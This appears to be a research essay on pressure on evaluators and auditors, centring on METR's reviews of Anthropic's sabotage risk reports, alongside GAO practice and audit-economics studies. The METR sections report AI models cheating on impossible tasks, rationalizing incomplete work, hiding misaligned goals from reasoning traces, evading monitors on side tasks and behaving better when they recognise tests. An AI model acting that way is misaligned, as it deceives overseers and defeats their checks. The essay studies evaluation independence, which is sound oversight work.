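This kind of pressure is common elsewhere too. *Are Some Countries More Prone to Pressure Evaluators than Others?* (2017) compares surveys from the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Switzerland. In every country, the main source of pressure was the person who had commissioned the evaluation. Lyn Pleger and Fritz Sager, who worked on the comparison, write in Social Science Space's *Prone to Pressure* (2016) that the requests ranged from changing the wording to misinterpreting the results. Among evaluators who had been pressured,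 49% in Germany and 90% in Switzerland had experienced it in more than one evaluation.

About half of the evaluators in the Swiss survey, *Don't tell me cause it hurts* (Pleger and Sager, 2016), had experienced pressure, and 60% (presumably of that half) had been asked to distort the content of their results. Pressure was more common in evaluations that judged a finished program than in those meant to improve a program or carried out before it began. If AI audits work the same way, an audit meant to assure the public will attract more pressure than private testing meant to help engineers, even if the same people do both. Pressure can also begin well before there is a draft, when the client and the evaluator are still agreeing on the contract.

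Many clients do not realize that they are applying pressure. American evaluators thought that the stakeholder had knowingly asked for misrepresentation in only about 40% of episodes. In an earlier survey that Schmidli and colleagues describe, Swiss clients said that evaluators rarely raised the subject with them. When researchers asked American and Swiss evaluators what might prevent pressure, the most common answer was reaching a fuller understanding of goals, purposes and roles at the start. This would help with a client who misunderstands what an evaluator does, but probably not with one who understands and wants a more favorable report.

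Schmidli and colleagues surveyed American clients too. Clients with more experience and more knowledge of evaluation standards were more likely to try to improve an evaluation, while dissatisfied clients made more potentially destructive attempts to influence it. The researchers emailed more than 55,000 addresses and received 62 usable responses, so these results are only a first indication.

### Publishing the disagreement

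The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, publishes much of the argument over a draft in the final report. It sends the draft to the audited agency and usually allows no more than 30 days for comments. An agency cannot delay the report by not responding. The final report normally reprints the agency's letter, and the GAO responds to it in a section titled "Agency Comments and Our Evaluation".

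Under the GAO's standards, government auditors should change a report when a comment is valid and supported by evidence, and explain their reasons when they disagree. Federal law also requires the GAO to state in the final report any significant change it made to a finding, conclusion or recommendation because of comments, and why.

In 2021, the GAO recommended that 13 federal agencies track which outside facial recognition systems their employees used and assess the risks. Twelve agencies agreed with both recommendations. The Postal Service agreed only partly with one. The GAO reported this and kept the recommendation.

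An invented case illustrates how much difference publication can make. A benefits agency uses software to flag claims that might be fraudulent. An auditor examines 2,000 claims from people with disabilities and 8,000 from other people. The software flagged 160 of the first group (8%) and 320 of the second (4%). The auditor writes in the draft that the software flags people with disabilities twice as often as other people and that the agency has not investigated why.

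The agency sends back three comments. It points out that 40 of the 160 flagged claims were dummy entries that its staff had created to test an update. It argues that people with disabilities submit more complicated claims, which deserve a closer look. It also says the draft might alarm claimants, and asks the auditor to replace the figures with a statement that the agency "continues to monitor" the software.

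The auditor checks the logs, confirms that the 40 entries were dummies and removes them. This leaves 120 flagged claims out of 1,960, or about 6.1%, so the software flags people with disabilities about one and a half times as often as other people. The auditor then asks for evidence that complicated claims are more often fraudulent, and the agency has none.

If the exchange is private, a firm auditor publishes the corrected figures, adds that the agency has not investigated the gap, and rejects the softer wording. The reader gets an accurate finding but does not learn that the agency disputed it or that the draft contained a mistake. A weaker auditor accepts all three comments and reports that the agency continues to monitor how its software treats different groups. The reader of that report does not learn that there is a gap and cannot tell that an earlier draft mentioned one.

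If the exchange is public, the report gives the corrected figures and explains why they changed. It also prints the agency's argument about complicated claims and the auditor's reply that the agency offered no evidence for it. Readers can see that the agency accepts the numbers but disagrees about what they mean, and an expert on benefit fraud who thinks the agency is right can supply the missing evidence. If everyone could read its letter, the agency probably wouldn't ask the auditor to remove the figures. A weak auditor would also find it harder to give in, because it would have to explain in the report why the figures had been removed.

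Agencies often send the GAO technical comments separately from their public comments, and the GAO may report only that it incorporated them "as appropriate". Agency officials also talk to the auditors before there is a formal draft. If an auditor drops a finding at that stage, or never writes it down because the agency is sure to object, it does not appear in any published letter.

An AI evaluator could easily adopt the GAO's format, and a company could write its letter without revealing its secrets. The GAO's position would be harder to copy. Congress pays for the GAO's work and the law gives it access to agencies' records, so an agency that dislikes the GAO's published reply cannot choose a different auditor next time, whereas most AI companies can.

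## What changed between drafts in METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has published some of its disagreements with Anthropic in a series of reviews that began in October 2025, even though Anthropic is free to choose another evaluator. Some of these reviews record which criticisms METR removed after talking to Anthropic, and why. Few other AI evaluations show outsiders how consultation changed the findings.

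METR reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe in some particular way. The first report dealt with sabotage, which Anthropic defined as "misaligned autonomous actions that contribute significantly to later catastrophic outcomes". A misaligned model pursues goals its developers did not intend. It might secretly spoil research meant to make later models safer. In its announcement, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Anthropic presents the report as practice for obligations it might later have under its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing dangerous capabilities.

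### How METR reviews a risk report

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes how METR reviewed the drafts. On August 20, 2025, Anthropic gave a small team at METR a draft of the report with the planned redactions marked. Soon afterwards, Anthropic shared a draft review by one of its internal teams. METR could discuss both documents with Anthropic's staff in a shared Slack channel. METR asked for more evidence, sent Anthropic its criticisms and read the revisions. The last revision arrived two days before METR finished its review on October 28. Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

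METR judged each major claim on whether Anthropic had supplied enough information, whether the reasoning supported the claim, and whether METR agreed with it. It then graded its disagreements as minor, significant or critical. A minor issue is very unlikely to change the report's key conclusion. A significant issue creates meaningful uncertainty about a claim, but METR does not think it affects the conclusion. A critical issue probably affects the conclusion. METR recorded no critical issues in October 2025, March 2026 or May 2026.

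These grades offer limited reassurance because they depend on whether METR believes the conclusion for other reasons. If its own tests convince METR that a model is harmless, it can grade even a very weak argument from the company as having no critical issues.

The official record also starts rather late. Before August 20, a few METR staff had given Anthropic informal feedback on earlier drafts, as individuals, and they may have persuaded the company to correct some mistakes before the record began. METR read the internal team's criticisms before finishing its own, which probably saved time but may have made its questions more like the company's. It would have been hard here to follow Scriven's advice that evaluators form their own view before learning the client's.

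### A corrected answer and an abandoned test

In October 2025, METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophic sabotage by Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 was low. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the published version listed 9 minor and 3 significant ones.

The total number of issues fell from 23 to 12, but some of the 12 were new, so METR must have removed more than 11 of the original issues. If five were new, for instance, it removed 16. METR wrote that Anthropic's final report addressed many of the earlier issues, but METR did not publish the earlier draft. It may also have downgraded some significant issues to minor ones.

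More is known about an exchange over how Anthropic had trained the models. Early in the review, METR sent Anthropic an assurance checklist of assumptions on which its assessment would depend. Anthropic had to say whether it could confirm each one and explain briefly. The assumptions included that nobody had trained the model to hide a dangerous ability, and that Anthropic knew of no reason why the model's written reasoning might look misleadingly innocent. The last items concerned METR's access, including whether Anthropic had held back anything essential. METR had used a similar checklist with OpenAI for GPT-5.

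A company can mislead by leaving an awkward fact out of a report, without writing anything false. A checklist like this makes that harder because the company is asked about such facts directly. METR also asked Anthropic to let its employees see the answers, so that they could object to any they knew were wrong. METR was unable to publish the answers.

Anthropic initially indicated that its training had rewarded or penalized its models' written reasoning only to a negligible extent. Models like Claude write out this reasoning before they answer, and researchers read it for signs of bad intentions. If training rewards or penalizes it, a model may learn to produce reasoning that looks acceptable. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further and found that the extent may not have been negligible. It revised parts of its report and later published information about the problem when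 it released another model.

Deployers usually send auditors factual corrections of the auditors' mistakes, but this one corrected Anthropic's own. It also strengthened METR's criticism. One of the three significant issues in the published review is that a model might hide misaligned goals by never writing about them, especially if its training had put pressure on its reasoning. An evaluator that had only read the report would probably not have learned that the training had done so.

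METR also tried to check Anthropic's answers by interviewing employees who had not seen those answers. Anthropic agreed and advertised for volunteers on Slack, and METR could contact the volunteers and other employees privately. By the time it published, METR had interviewed only one person, whose account had no substantial inconsistencies with the checklist.

One interview is very weak evidence. If an answer is false and one in five of the relevant employees knows it, METR would miss the problem 80% of the time by interviewing one employee at random, but only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰) by interviewing ten. Volunteers are also not a random sample. METR could not directly verify other information either, such as Anthropic's estimates of how much more computation had gone into its newer model. The October review therefore depended heavily on Anthropic's good faith, and a company determined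 to deceive METR could probably have done so.

For this review, METR also considered using its own collection of examples of AI misbehavior to test the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its models for bad behavior. It dropped the idea after consulting Anthropic's researchers, having decided that the test was unlikely to be useful because the behaviors in the collection did not closely match those the company was looking for.

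The decision not to run the test may well have been right, since a badly matched test could have made good monitoring look poor. But METR made it with advice from the company whose monitoring would have been tested, and without a result we can't tell whether that advice was good. In the formula for expected findings, the decision lowered d, the chance of detecting a flaw, and it meant the test produced no finding that anyone could later delete. METR did disclose what had happened, and it recommended that Anthropic evaluate its monitoring in other ways.

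Consultation about redactions gave the public slightly more information. METR thought Anthropic's cuts were small and justified, but advised the company to summarize some of what it had removed about differences between its models. The final report included such a summary. Under the two organizations' confidentiality agreement, Anthropic then read METR's review before publication and changed nothing.

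### Two reviews of one report

METR's October review covered a report that Anthropic had already improved in response to METR's criticisms, so readers could not see what the company's own checks had missed. METR corrected this weakness in the next round.

In March 2026, METR published two reviews of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by a newer model, Claude Opus 4.6. The first *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses the draft METR received on February 11. METR sent Anthropic its criticisms on February 25, and Anthropic returned a revised report six days later. The second *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) assesses that revision. In a blog post introducing the reviews, METR (2026) recommended the one on the February draft because it covers the report "as originally received".

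METR published both, so readers can see the flaws and the fixes. Companies might respond by polishing their drafts before sharing them, but that wouldn't be a bad outcome.

In both documents, METR also marked issues that Anthropic had resolved through private correspondence. The review of the February draft has three. For example, Anthropic had reported that the new model refused to help with AI safety research less often than earlier models did. METR had complained that this was little evidence of anything unless someone knew the cause. METR withdrew the complaint after Anthropic privately explained the cause, which the public still doesn't know.

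METR told its readers more about the other two. It had wanted to know whether the model's written reasoning mentioned decisions to cheat on impossible tasks, and Anthropic replied that it generally did. METR had also objected that Anthropic gave no score for a test the company considered unreliable. Anthropic told METR the score was low and then added information to its report, and METR removed the issue from its second review.

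In a fourth case, private evidence reduced METR's concern but did not fully resolve it. Anthropic had used an AI model to scan its training tasks for incentives to seek power. After seeing more of the results, METR downgraded its objection from significant to minor. It also reported that the scan had failed to run on 4% of the tasks, which Anthropic had told it privately. Anthropic staff had reviewed those tasks and found them no more worrying than the rest.

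Private information did not always help the company. Anthropic had found in tests that the model was much better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. The company then told METR that the experiments had methodological problems and that the model was probably less capable of this than reported. METR became slightly less worried about this ability, but slightly more inclined to expect undetected mistakes in Anthropic's other experiments.

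After Anthropic revised its report, METR removed two significant issues, six minor ones, and the one about the missing score, and printed the full text of all nine in its second review. One of the significant issues was that Anthropic had assumed dangerous goals would come mainly from reinforcement learning, when they might also come from other stages of training. After the revision, METR went from "mostly agree" to "agree" on the claim that the company's training was unlikely to produce such goals. In the other significant issue, METR said Anthropic should explain more clearly what capabilities a model would need to commit sabotage, preferably in a testable form.

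In two of the minor issues, METR complained that Anthropic had stated something without giving its reasoning. Anthropic could have answered either complaint by adding the reasoning or deleting the sentence, and METR could reasonably have dropped the issue in both cases. But readers would learn something only if Anthropic added the reasoning.

Another minor issue shows that when METR drops a criticism of a report, the model has not necessarily improved. Anthropic had written that the model made no apparent attempts to obscure what it was doing from anyone reading its reasoning. METR objected that the model often seemed to rationalize incomplete work, for example by calling a result "directionally correct". In the second review, METR no longer disputes Anthropic's sentence, but it still lists the same behavior among the things the model did wrong.

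METR also softened some of the issues it kept. In the first review, it judged that Opus 4.6 differed enough from its predecessor that the older model's good behavior gave little assurance about the newer one. In the second, it wrote that the differences were "plausibly" large enough, and it no longer asked for experiments to support Anthropic's view. Readers could notice the added "plausibly" only by comparing the two reviews. METR says generally that it updated the text where Anthropic had resolved part of a disagreement, which may explain these changes.

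METR kept its most important objection, that the model might recognize Anthropic's safety tests as tests and behave better than usual. It had raised this as a significant issue in October 2025, and in March it called the sensitivity of these tests its primary disagreement with the company. METR also noticed that a caveat from the 2025 report was missing. That report's conclusions had depended partly on the assumption that no other major AI developer was using Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards. In both reviews, METR asked Anthropic to restore this assumption. An evaluator new to the company might not have noticed the omission.

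Anthropic had a general right to veto publication but did not use it. METR said it hoped to replace the veto with a right to redact. During the publication review, METR reworded one minor issue to reveal less about how Anthropic had trained the new model. METR says none of its major conclusions depended on what it removed.

A vetoed review would never be published, so readers can't tell from the published reviews how readily a company uses its veto. But METR was free throughout to tell people that it was reviewing the report, so they would at least have noticed if no review had appeared.

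### The survey of 16 employees

In both March reviews, METR criticized a small survey that Anthropic had used to show that Opus 4.6 could not take over AI research. Most of the company's tests were no longer much help because the model did too well on them. So Anthropic asked 16 employees whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools, and reported that none believed it could.

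At first, though, three had said it was likely and two had said it was already possible. Anthropic contacted these five and reported that they had either been thinking of a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. METR objected that employees might have felt pressure to change their answers, and graded this as a minor issue, but it accepted that all five had changed them.

METR learned otherwise when it reviewed another Anthropic report from February 2026 that relied on the same survey. This time, Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question after the follow-up. According to METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), the accurate result was that 15 people thought there was less than a 50% chance and one had not answered directly. METR had repeated Anthropic's mistake in March and found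 it only because it asked again.

METR's other criticisms of the survey were more serious. The lowest probability respondents could choose was "less than 50%", so the answers could not show that the chance was small. If 15 people had each put it at 40%, the survey would have looked reassuringly unanimous. METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, because of its earlier experiments with software developers. The survey's title and wording, including a reference to capabilities "we don't expect to see", might also have encouraged cautious answers.

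METR also thought that Anthropic was wrong to focus on ruling out full automation of research. Even if a model could not replace researchers entirely, it might do all the engineering and run all the experiments while people chose the direction, and research could then speed up enormously.

In May 2026, METR again released two reviews. The original covers the report as it stood on April 27. The updated one accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make, and leaves out two issues. The significant one was the miscounted answer. The minor one was that Anthropic had omitted the word "modest" when describing the improvements to the model's tools, which made the result sound slightly stronger.

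METR removed these two issues because it expected Anthropic to fix them. It disclosed this, but a hurried reader could still get the wrong impression. In the original review's summary, METR (2026) reports a significant issue with how Anthropic presented the evidence. In the updated summary, it reports no such issues and explains in a footnote that it is assuming Anthropic will correct the survey result. METR again recommended the original review.

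METR kept its main judgment that the evidence in Anthropic's report was inadequate to establish that the risk was very low. On that evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion and might have graded some issues as critical. It agreed with the conclusion because of its own test results, and because people had used the model for months without credible reports of it automating much research in any dangerous field. This is reasonable evidence about the model, but the public use came after Anthropic had released it. Anthropic had a veto, as in March, but did not use it and made no redactions.

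METR advised Anthropic to survey more people, use neutral wording, and describe how much experience respondents had with the model. It also suggested adding an option such as "less than 1%", or letting people write in any percentage. It is unclear whether Anthropic has redesigned the survey this way. The March and May reviews don't show whether it has, because Anthropic ran the survey before METR wrote either of them.

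Anthropic did change the question it was trying to answer. The contents page of its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automated AI research. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that the company's July policy tests whether progress has become twice as fast as its fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, plausibly because of AI. This fits METR's argument that speed matters as well as full automation. But Anthropic may have had its own reasons for the change, since it was already monitoring for signs of acceleration when METR made that argument.

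### A threshold at twice the speed

By August 2026, Anthropic had raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", according to a commentary on its new report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). It kept its estimate of the risk from automated research at "low", but was less confident in it.

METR reviewed the two subjects separately. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the October review as relatively lightweight because it was based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither. After hearing from the company, the reviewers improved their methodology and made other minor changes, but did not change their conclusions.

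The November review of automated research was part of METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic, so METR saw far more than it had in earlier rounds. METR accepted that the risk was low but thought the July models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

The disagreement was partly about how to describe the speedup. Anthropic's public version described it as "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that METR used figures from the private version to calculate that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

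Nobody can measure the speed of research precisely enough for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.3 and was as likely to be too low as too high, there would be about a 46% chance that the true figure was above 2. The chance would be smaller if, as Anthropic believed, its central estimate was probably too high. "Not yet" would describe the central estimate accurately, but it would also lead most readers to think that the true figure was well below the threshold.

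This was a dispute over interpretation, and both sides could defend their wording. The wording mattered because Anthropic had accepted in its February report that it would need to write more comprehensive risk reports if it became less confident that its models could not automate research.

In early November, Anthropic wrote in a document for investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. The company had newer models by then, so this doesn't show that METR was right about July. Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence, thought the company seemed to have crossed the threshold already.

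Anthropic redacted nothing in METR's text in May, when METR was mainly judging a survey and an argument. In November it heavily redacted METR's assessment of acceleration, because METR had by then seen much more of what the company wanted to keep secret. Anthropic still did not have to let anyone check the August report. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in governing the company, could have asked for an external review, but Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it had not done so when the August report came out.

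### Which changes can be sorted

An issue that METR removed could have been a mistake, a problem that had been repaired, or a true finding that METR dropped. Outsiders can tell which for some of the issues, depending on how much METR published in each round. The March and May figures in this table come from counting the issues in METR's published texts.

| Review | Issues in earlier version | Issues in later version | What readers can learn about the removed issues |
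|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 17 minor, 6 significant | 9 minor, 3 significant | Only the totals, and that Anthropic addressed many of them |
| March 2026 | 15 minor, 8 significant | 9 minor, 6 significant | Their full text |
| May 2026 | 4 minor, 5 significant | 3 minor, 4 significant | Their full text and the change that METR expected |

The share of issues that METR removed fell from almost half in October to about a fifth in May, but this doesn't show that METR became firmer, because it reviewed different reports and Anthropic had about two months to revise the first one.

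Few of the removed issues look plainly mistaken. The closest is METR's complaint in March that nobody had explained why the new model refused less often, which METR withdrew after hearing an explanation. The complaint was still true of the published report, which did not include the explanation. The clearest factual mistakes in the series were Anthropic's answer about training pressure and the survey result that METR repeated. In both cases, further questions led to a more critical finding.

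METR deleted eight issues in March, besides the one about the missing score, because Anthropic had revised its report, and two in May because it expected revisions. These make up most of the documented removals. The revisions did not change the model. Anthropic could have resolved an issue by adding evidence or by claiming less, and METR's list of removed issues does not show which it did. In some cases readers can check by looking in the public version for the sentences that METR quoted and objected to in the February draft.

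There is no documented case of METR dropping a true finding because Anthropic wanted it to. The closest examples are the abandoned test, which never produced a finding, and the issue METR reworded to protect confidential information. The absence of such a case counts in METR's favor, especially for March and May, when METR published enough for others to check. But METR wrote the whole record itself, and an evaluator that had given in to a client would be unlikely to report it.

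The October removals covered at least 11 issues, and outsiders cannot tell whether each was dropped because of a misunderstanding, a repair or a concession. They also cannot classify the criticisms that METR raised and abandoned before writing them up. For the review it released in May, METR began work on March 6 and sent Anthropic its first itemized list of disagreements on March 25. If a researcher raised an objection on Slack in the first week and withdrew it in the second, it would not appear in either version.

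## How fees and repeat engagements affect what auditors report

When an auditor drops an objection before writing it down, outsiders usually can't find out why, but they can ask what the auditor would have risked by keeping it. Economists have studied this risk mostly in accounting firms, which depend on fees from the companies they audit and hope to be rehired the next year.

### What an auditor can lose by reporting a problem

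*Auditor size and audit quality* (DeAngelo, 1981) defines audit quality as a combination of discovering breaches and reporting them. By this measure, an auditor who discovers 80% of breaches and reports half of those is no better than one who discovers half and reports 80% of those, because both report 40% of all breaches. But the two auditors need different remedies. Training might help the second find more breaches, while the first already finds most of them and doesn't report half of what it finds.

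*On the Economics of Product Differentiation in Auditing* (Simunic and Stein, 1986) quotes the full definition, which refers to the probability as the market assesses it. Investors can't watch an audit, so they rely on what they believe about the auditor. An auditor whose work gets worse may therefore keep its good reputation for some time.

DeAngelo explained in another 1981 paper why an auditor might keep quiet. The first audit of a company costs more than later ones because the auditor has to learn how the company operates. Firms competing for a new client therefore offer a first-year fee below their costs, a practice called low-balling, and expect to make the money back in later years. They can't do so if the client leaves early, which lets the client put pressure on the auditor even if neither of them ever mentions leaving.

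An auditor that hides a problem to please one client may lose its other clients if they find out. In DeAngelo's theory, the risk of losing future profits from those other clients discourages the auditor from cheating. Larger firms have more of these profits to lose, so DeAngelo expected them to be more independent.

Suppose an accounting firm expects to earn 50,000 a year from a client for another six years, or 300,000 in total if future income is not discounted. The firm then discovers that the client has overstated its profits. If the firm reports this, the client will leave with probability 0.4, so the expected loss from reporting is 120,000 (0.4 × 300,000). If the firm stays silent, someone will expose it with probability 0.05, and it will then lose half of its other business, which is worth 2 million in total. The expected loss from silence is therefore 50,000 (0.05 × 1 million), so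 a firm that cared only about money would stay silent.

A larger firm with the same client and 8 million in other business would lose 4 million if someone exposed its silence. Its expected loss is 200,000 if it stays silent and 120,000 if it reports, so it is better off reporting. The two expected losses are equal for a firm with 4.8 million in other business.

The smaller firm would also be better off reporting if the probability of exposure were above 12%, or if it expected to keep the client for only two more years, because it would then be risking just 40,000. Real auditors also have consciences and professional licenses, so these calculations show only their financial incentives.

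Size also helps less if most of a firm's income comes from one client, because even a large firm would find that client hard to criticize. Arruñada (2000), in *Audit Quality*, treats the spread of fee income across clients as the main factor in an auditor's private incentives to do good work.

Simunic and Stein had doubts about the theory. They pointed out that nobody had shown that auditors' costs fall significantly as they get to know a client. They also found the link between a firm's other business and its chance of discovering a breach very vague. Fear of exposure gives a firm a reason to report the breaches it knows about, but doesn't by itself make its staff better at finding them.

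The early tests that Simunic and Stein reviewed were inconclusive. If the eight largest firms did better audits, they should have been able to charge more for them. They apparently charged more in a sample of 136 Australian companies but not in a sample of 397 American ones.

### Whether audits get better or worse over time

As auditors get to know a company, they learn where its records are and which of its explanations make sense, so they should discover more. But an auditor who has checked the same warehouse for nine years without finding anything may look less carefully in the tenth. By then the managers also know what the auditor usually checks, and the two sides may have become friends. Familiarity can therefore make auditors less likely to discover problems and less likely to report the ones they find.

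These effects can cancel out. Suppose an auditor discovers 40% of breaches in the first year and reports 90% of those. Ten years later, the same auditor discovers 60% but reports only 60% of those. Audit quality is 36% in both years, so a researcher who looked only at that figure would conclude that the length of the relationship made no difference.

Studies disagree about how audit quality changes the longer a partner stays with a client. Of the earlier studies listed in *On the Economics of Audit Partner Tenure and Rotation* (Gipper, Hail and Leuz, 2017), two, published in 2006 and 2015, found that quality fell, while two from 2008 found that it rose. Chi and Huang (2005) found that quality first rose and then fell, as one would expect if learning matters most in the early years and familiarity later.

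The studies disagree partly because nobody can count the breaches that auditors miss. Researchers use substitutes, such as how often companies later correct their accounts, and these can be hard to interpret. If a company corrects its old accounts soon after a new audit partner arrives, the new partner may have caught something the previous one missed. In a 2017 study of American audit partners, Laurion and colleagues found that errors were no more or less common after a change of partner, but companies discovered and announced more of them.

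Gipper and colleagues had much better data than most researchers because the US audit regulator gave them confidential records on 3,333 clients of six large firms from 2008 to 2014. American audit partners have to give up a client after five years. On average, they found no decline in quality over those five years and little evidence that a new partner improved the audit. Their tests could detect quite small changes in some measures. They suggest that five years may be too short for serious harm, or that American oversight is strict enough to prevent it. We therefore can't infer much from their results about an auditor who stays for 15 years in a field with no regulator.

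The fees also followed the pattern that DeAngelo had predicted. A company that hired a new audit firm paid much less in the first year, even though the firm worked many more hours. The new firm made up most of the difference over the first five years.

After such a change, the new auditor was more likely to report a serious weakness in the company's financial controls, and the regulator's inspectors were more likely to find fault with the new auditor's work. A new firm may therefore notice more problems and also make more mistakes. But companies in trouble may be more likely to change auditors, which could explain part of both results.

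Laws that force companies to change auditors partly solve this problem, because companies then change even when they have no other reason to. Italy has required listed companies to change audit firms since 1975. *Fresh-look effect of audit firm and audit partner rotations?* (Federsel, 2024) reviews the Italian studies, whose results also conflict. Cameran and colleagues (2015) found that audits were worse in the first years after a compulsory change, even though the new firms spent more hours on them. Corbella and colleagues (2015) found no difference when one of the four largest firms replaced another, but an improvement when one smaller firm replaced another. Horton and colleagues (2021) found that Italian companies benefited from changing partners but gained nothing extra from changing firms.

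Studies of compulsory auditor changes elsewhere are just as mixed. In South Korea, one study found that changing firms had no effect on audit quality, and another found that it improved quality. In China, audits were better in both the departing partner's last year and the new partner's first. The departing partners may have been more careful because they knew someone else would soon look at their work.

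Regulators have drawn different conclusions from this evidence. In 2014, the European Union adopted a ten-year limit on how long a firm can audit the same company, although member countries can extend it to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or 24 if two firms share the audit. The US regulator considered a similar rule but dropped it after legislators objected (Tysiac, *Mandatory audit firm rotation rules published in EU*).

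Federsel's own study may be the most useful for AI audits because it looked at what auditors paid attention to. Since the European reform, auditors have had to describe the most important issues in each audit. Federsel compared these descriptions from year to year, using 6,103 annual reports from 2018 to 2022 for 1,542 companies in 29 countries. When the audit firm and partner stayed the same, 19% of the issues were new. The share was only 22% with a new partner from the same firm, but 37% with a new firm. Most of this difference remained after Federsel adjusted for the company's size, finances and other characteristics.

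However, the average report listed about two and a half issues whether or not the firm had changed, because new firms also dropped more of the old issues. Federsel's results show that a new firm looks at different things, but not that it does a better audit. Nobody has a complete list of what can go wrong in AI, so different questions may be useful even if the new evaluator is no better than the old one. Changing only the lead evaluator probably wouldn't produce many different questions.

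### What returning auditors reported in factories

Companies that sell clothes and toys often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on safety, pay and working hours, and hire "social auditors" to check. These audits can fail badly. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of whom were trapped behind locked emergency exits.

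Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, studied 16,795 such audits conducted by one of the world's largest social auditing companies between 2004 and 2009. The audits covered 5,819 factories in 66 countries, and about 70% of them took place in China. Auditors marked each item on a standard list of violations, including child labor, unpaid minimum wages and blocked exits, as present or absent. They reported an average of 6.5 violations per audit.

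The researchers tested whether the number of reported violations depended on who did the audit. They compared each factory mainly with itself, using only factories with at least two audits. This removed the effect of lasting differences between factories, such as size or location. They also adjusted for the year, the number of auditors, whether the factory knew the auditors were coming, and how many audits it had already had in the sample.

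The adjustment for earlier audits was particularly important because an auditor can return only for a later audit, and later audits found fewer violations. Factories averaged 9.1 violations in their first audit and 4.4 from the sixth onward, perhaps because they had fixed some of the problems. Without the adjustment, returning auditors would have seemed more lenient than they were.

| What differed between audits | Difference in reported violations |
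|---|---|
| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| The best-trained member had taken one more training course | About 2% more |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Someone on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |

Teams also reported more violations if their longest-serving member had worked for the auditing company longer, though the gain leveled off after about six years. General auditing experience thus had the opposite effect from experience with a particular factory, which reduced the number of violations reported. An organization can therefore use experienced auditors without sending the same people back each time.

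Most of these differences are small. Audits by a returning auditor averaged 6.2 violations instead of 6.5, and audits paid for by the supplier averaged 5.9. In the researchers' model, an audit paid for by the supplier and done by a returning auditor would have about 12% fewer violations than an audit with neither condition. These figures don't separate serious violations, such as locked exits, from minor ones, such as incomplete first-aid kits, so we can't tell which kind was missing.

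The result for returning auditors is also less certain than the result for payment. When the researchers looked only at audits by two or more people, or left out each factory's first audit, the estimated effects of a returning auditor and of training were smaller and no longer statistically significant. The effect of who paid remained significant in every group they tried.

Short and colleagues did not assign auditors at random, so they could not prove that any of these differences caused the change in violations, though they had some reason to think so. Managers at the auditing company said they chose auditors by language, availability and the need for a qualified team leader. If so, they were not deliberately sending familiar auditors to the better factories. Buyers nearly always decided which factories to audit and who would pay. Still, something the researchers had not measured could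 have affected both the choice of auditor and the number of violations. For example, an auditor might be more willing to return to a factory that had recently hired a cooperative manager, who might also have reduced the violations.

The researchers also had no independent record of the true conditions in the factories. A returning auditor might miss violations, or notice them and leave them out. Or the factory might look better because it had made a special effort to fix whatever that auditor cared about on the previous visit. The researchers could not separate these explanations, and called for randomized experiments. One such experiment, on environmental auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, had already tested whether it matters who pays the auditor.

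Few of the managers Short and colleagues interviewed at auditing companies worried about sending the same auditors back to a site. Several thought it saved money because the auditors already knew the site, and clients rarely asked about it. That familiarity may also make audits slightly less critical, which a company that looks only at price will not notice.

### Evaluators who take no fee

Some of the best-known AI evaluators, such as METR and Transluce, have examined companies without taking payment from them. Without payment, the fee drops out of DeAngelo's calculation, but these evaluators can still want to be asked back.

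An AI evaluator that loses access to a company's unreleased models, records and staff may have little to report that outsiders could not find out themselves. An evaluator that receives a model before release can publish its results when most people are paying attention. Working with a leading developer can also give an evaluator standing with governments, donors and possible recruits. These benefits continue only if the company keeps inviting the evaluator, so they can influence a report just as future profits can. METR acknowledges that its work relies on good relationships with companies.

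An evaluator that charges the company no fee can still do the equivalent of low-balling. It may accept strict redaction rights or a very short visit the first time, hoping for better terms later. Having made those concessions, it has a stake in being invited back.

AI evaluators are also less able than accounting firms to spread their risk. An accounting firm with 400 equally valuable clients loses 0.25% of its business if one leaves. An evaluator that works with four developers loses a quarter of its access if one leaves, so even a financially secure evaluator may depend heavily on each developer. Developers can choose among several evaluators, and Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favorable auditors.

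Individual evaluators may have their own reasons to please a company. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026) criticizes AEF-1, the standard for evaluators' working terms that Transluce plans to use. Evaluators following AEF-1 state whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the company or a direct competitor. Someone who left the company last month, or is discussing a job there, can truthfully answer no. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks about competing interests from the previous 48 months. Bak-Coleman also argues that AEF-1 cannot deal with the promise of future access.

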